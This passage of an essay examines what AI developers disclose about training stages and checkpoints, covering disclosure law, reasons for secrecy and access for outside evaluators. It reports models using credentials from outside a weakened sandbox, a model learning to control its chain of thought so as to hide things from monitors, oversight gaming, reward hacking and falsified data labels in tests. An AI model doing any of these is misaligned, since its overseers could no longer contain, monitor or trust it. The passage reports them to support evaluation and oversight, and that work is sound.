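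Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks apart. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A researcher trying to find out whether new data, a new training stage or a different order of stages caused the drop would have only the two finished models to compare.

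### Behaviour reported during training

Both companies test their models during training and publish a small part of what they find. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training". It also says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

The clearest published result is OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra became better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, over the course of reinforcement learning. OpenAI had not seen this in previous models. A model that can easily control its reasoning could leave out signs of misbehaviour, which would make the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

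Like most tracking results, this one from a released frontier model shows when the ability grew but not why. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward particular content in the chain of thought to any significant extent, and it considers changes in architecture an unlikely cause. The ability rose together with the model's skill at solving tasks without written reasoning, so greater general ability might explain both. OpenAI plans to study whether the increase can be reversed in future training runs. If it changed only one part of the training between two runs, comparing them could identify a cause.

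The card also tracks what OpenAI calls oversight gaming, in which a model behaves well on a test apparently because it has reasoned about how someone will grade or monitor it. OpenAI measures this only among answers that count as aligned. The share of aligned answers changes during training, and so may the length of the reasoning, as OpenAI points out. The rate of oversight gaming can therefore rise or fall because different answers are counted. A similar shift happens during pretraining, as the set of usable answers from a base model grows.

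Astra's written reasoning mentioned grading and monitoring slightly more often as training went on, by an amount that varied by dataset. If a model gets better at recognising tests, its scores on a values test can improve between checkpoints while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same. OpenAI advises treating such scores much like scores on a test the model saw in training. The experiments on small models mostly avoid this confound.

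One partial control is to drop every case in which the model writes that it may be in a test. OpenAI did this when comparing two finished models on simulated coding work by its own employees. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol across all tasks, and about 57% fewer without those cases. Astra's advantage therefore did not depend on suspicion that the models expressed in writing. The check misses suspicion that a model doesn't write down, which becomes a bigger problem as models learn to control their reasoning.

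Anthropic takes snapshots of its models at various points in training, but reports results for the final snapshots unless it states otherwise. Its card for Fable 5.1 includes a review of training data that covers lying and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) in reinforcement learning. It also reports that the model expressed distress during post-training slightly less often than other recent models. This compares models in the same stage, so it doesn't show how the tendency changed between stages.

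### Research on test models

Frontier developers publish more about the effects of training stages when the model is not a product. For its study of alignment midtraining, OpenAI imitated a production pipeline on a model the size of o4-mini and reported how test scores changed during reinforcement learning. Scores on the chat tests generally improved, except on blackmail. On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the model that had trained on documents about misaligned AIs improved and then got worse, while the other two models stayed level or declined slightly.

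This study gives more detail about one stage than the GPT-6 Astra card gives for most behaviours. But it doesn't show that any OpenAI product was trained on such documents, or that a much larger model would respond the same way. Astra's card, published six months later, confirms that OpenAI changed a released model's pretraining data to improve alignment, but doesn't connect the change to this study.

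The study gives some indication of how developers choose between early and late placement. The researchers tested midtraining because it is easier to try safely than a change to pretraining, and therefore more likely to be adopted. They add that earlier placement might work better. If other developers reason similarly, late placement may become common because it is convenient, whether or not it has the more lasting effect on a model's values.

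Google DeepMind's comparison of SFT-only Gemini models with the production versions is partly research on test models and partly disclosure about released ones. It showed that the later training stages added little to the safety behaviours it examined, but it did not reveal what data each stage contained. The study omitted the later stages rather than reordering them, so it does not measure the effect of order.

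### What the law requires, and who sees it

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers the training process, including its methods and main design choices. The form in the accompanying code of practice asks for a general description of the main training stages. That description is fairly close to the first item an outsider needs, but developers must provide the document only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request, and not to researchers or the public.

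OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows the official template, which covers data sources and total amounts but not training stages. For text, developers choose one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. OpenAI chose the highest. It also reports using other models to write training examples for purposes that include instruction following, reasoning and safety, but gives no amounts for any of them.

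The dates in the document are weak evidence about timing. OpenAI stopped crawling the web for the model around May 2026 but collected some training data as late as 6 August, four weeks before the release on 3 September. Pretraining a model of this size takes a long time, so the newest data probably went into post-training. The summary doesn't specify what that data was or whether it was related to values.

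The figures may also stay the same while the model changes, because OpenAI says they apply to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Anthropic has published a similar document for Claude Opus 5, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026).

American state laws on frontier models require even less disclosure about training. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report with summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. It does not require them to describe their training stages, and it lets them redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also mainly covers safety frameworks and incident reports.

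AB 2013, a separate California law on training data, comes closer to covering timing because it requires developers to publish a summary that includes the dates they first used their datasets. But these dates do not show where in the final training run a dataset appeared. A developer might use a dataset in small trials in January and put it in the last billion tokens of the final run in June.

### Reasons for withholding the schedule

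Competition is the most direct reason for developers to keep the schedule itself private. A good order of stages may take many expensive trials to find, and a rival could copy it from a few pages of text. The word "proprietary" in Anthropic's description of its data suggests this concern. Developers also worry about distillation, in which someone trains another model on their model's outputs. Help Net Security, writing about Anthropic, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both describe concerns about distillation or measures against it. A company that tries to keep rivals from learning from its model's answers is unlikely to publish its training recipe.

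Security and misuse are stronger reasons to withhold checkpoints than to withhold a description of the schedule. A late checkpoint has nearly all of the model's abilities but may lack some of its safety training. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models without safeguards, which would be dangerous if malicious users obtained it. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them because it concluded that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Neither concern prevents a developer from disclosing, for example, that SFT came before reinforcement learning and used about 1% as many tokens as pretraining.

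A detailed schedule could be of some help to an attacker trying to corrupt the training data. OpenAI's risk analysis for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers that a model working as a researcher could itself produce unsuitable training data or alter test results. Such a model, like any other attacker, would benefit from knowing which stage has the most lasting effect. Developers therefore have a reason to keep exact dates and file lists private, but a rough outline would give attackers little beyond what open projects such as Olmo 3 have already published.

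### Access for outside evaluators

Developers can let outsiders test checkpoints without sharing the weights, and they already do so for some safety tests. Anthropic gives external evaluators different versions of a model, "for example with harmlessness training, without it, or both". Giving both versions the same values test would show how much the harmlessness training affected the results, if the versions differed in no other way.

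The evaluation group METR tested an early version of the model that became Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz reports that this version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, and he raises the possibility that Anthropic weakened the released model on purpose. A result from one checkpoint may not hold for the release, so an evaluator needs to run the same test on both.

Testing time is another limit. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read its chain of thought on only two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, because the testing period was short and the model often wrote that it might be in a test (in 50.6% of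 samples at the highest reasoning setting).

Evaluators can also check information that the public doesn't see. For *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would ask internal and external reviewers whether its redactions were appropriate. The report has a chapter on how the company monitors training.

The same arrangements could cover schedules. A developer could publish the order of its stages with rounded token counts, save three neighbouring checkpoints on each side of every stage boundary, and let an evaluator test them through a private connection. Four boundaries would give 24 checkpoints, so a test of 1,000 dilemmas would need 24,000 answers, far fewer than the 219,800 estimated earlier for the smaller of the two tracking designs. For base models, the connection would have to return the probabilities of fixed answers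 as well as text.

Saved checkpoints can also be evaluated with tests written after training. After Astra had finished training, OpenAI wrote two of its tests of whether the model respects restrictions, so Astra could not have trained on them and OpenAI could not have used the scores to adjust the training. An evaluator who ran similar tests on the older checkpoints would be able to plot scores over the course of training without either problem. The evaluator would have to keep the questions private, or the developer could tune the next model to them.

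None of this would measure a schedule effect, because each developer would still have trained its model in only one order. To measure one, an evaluator and a developer could agree on a small experiment, such as swapping two post-training blocks in a smaller model from the same family. The developer would train both versions on its own data and computers, and the evaluator would choose in advance what to measure and then test the two models. The public would then learn the size of the effect without seeing the data or the weights.
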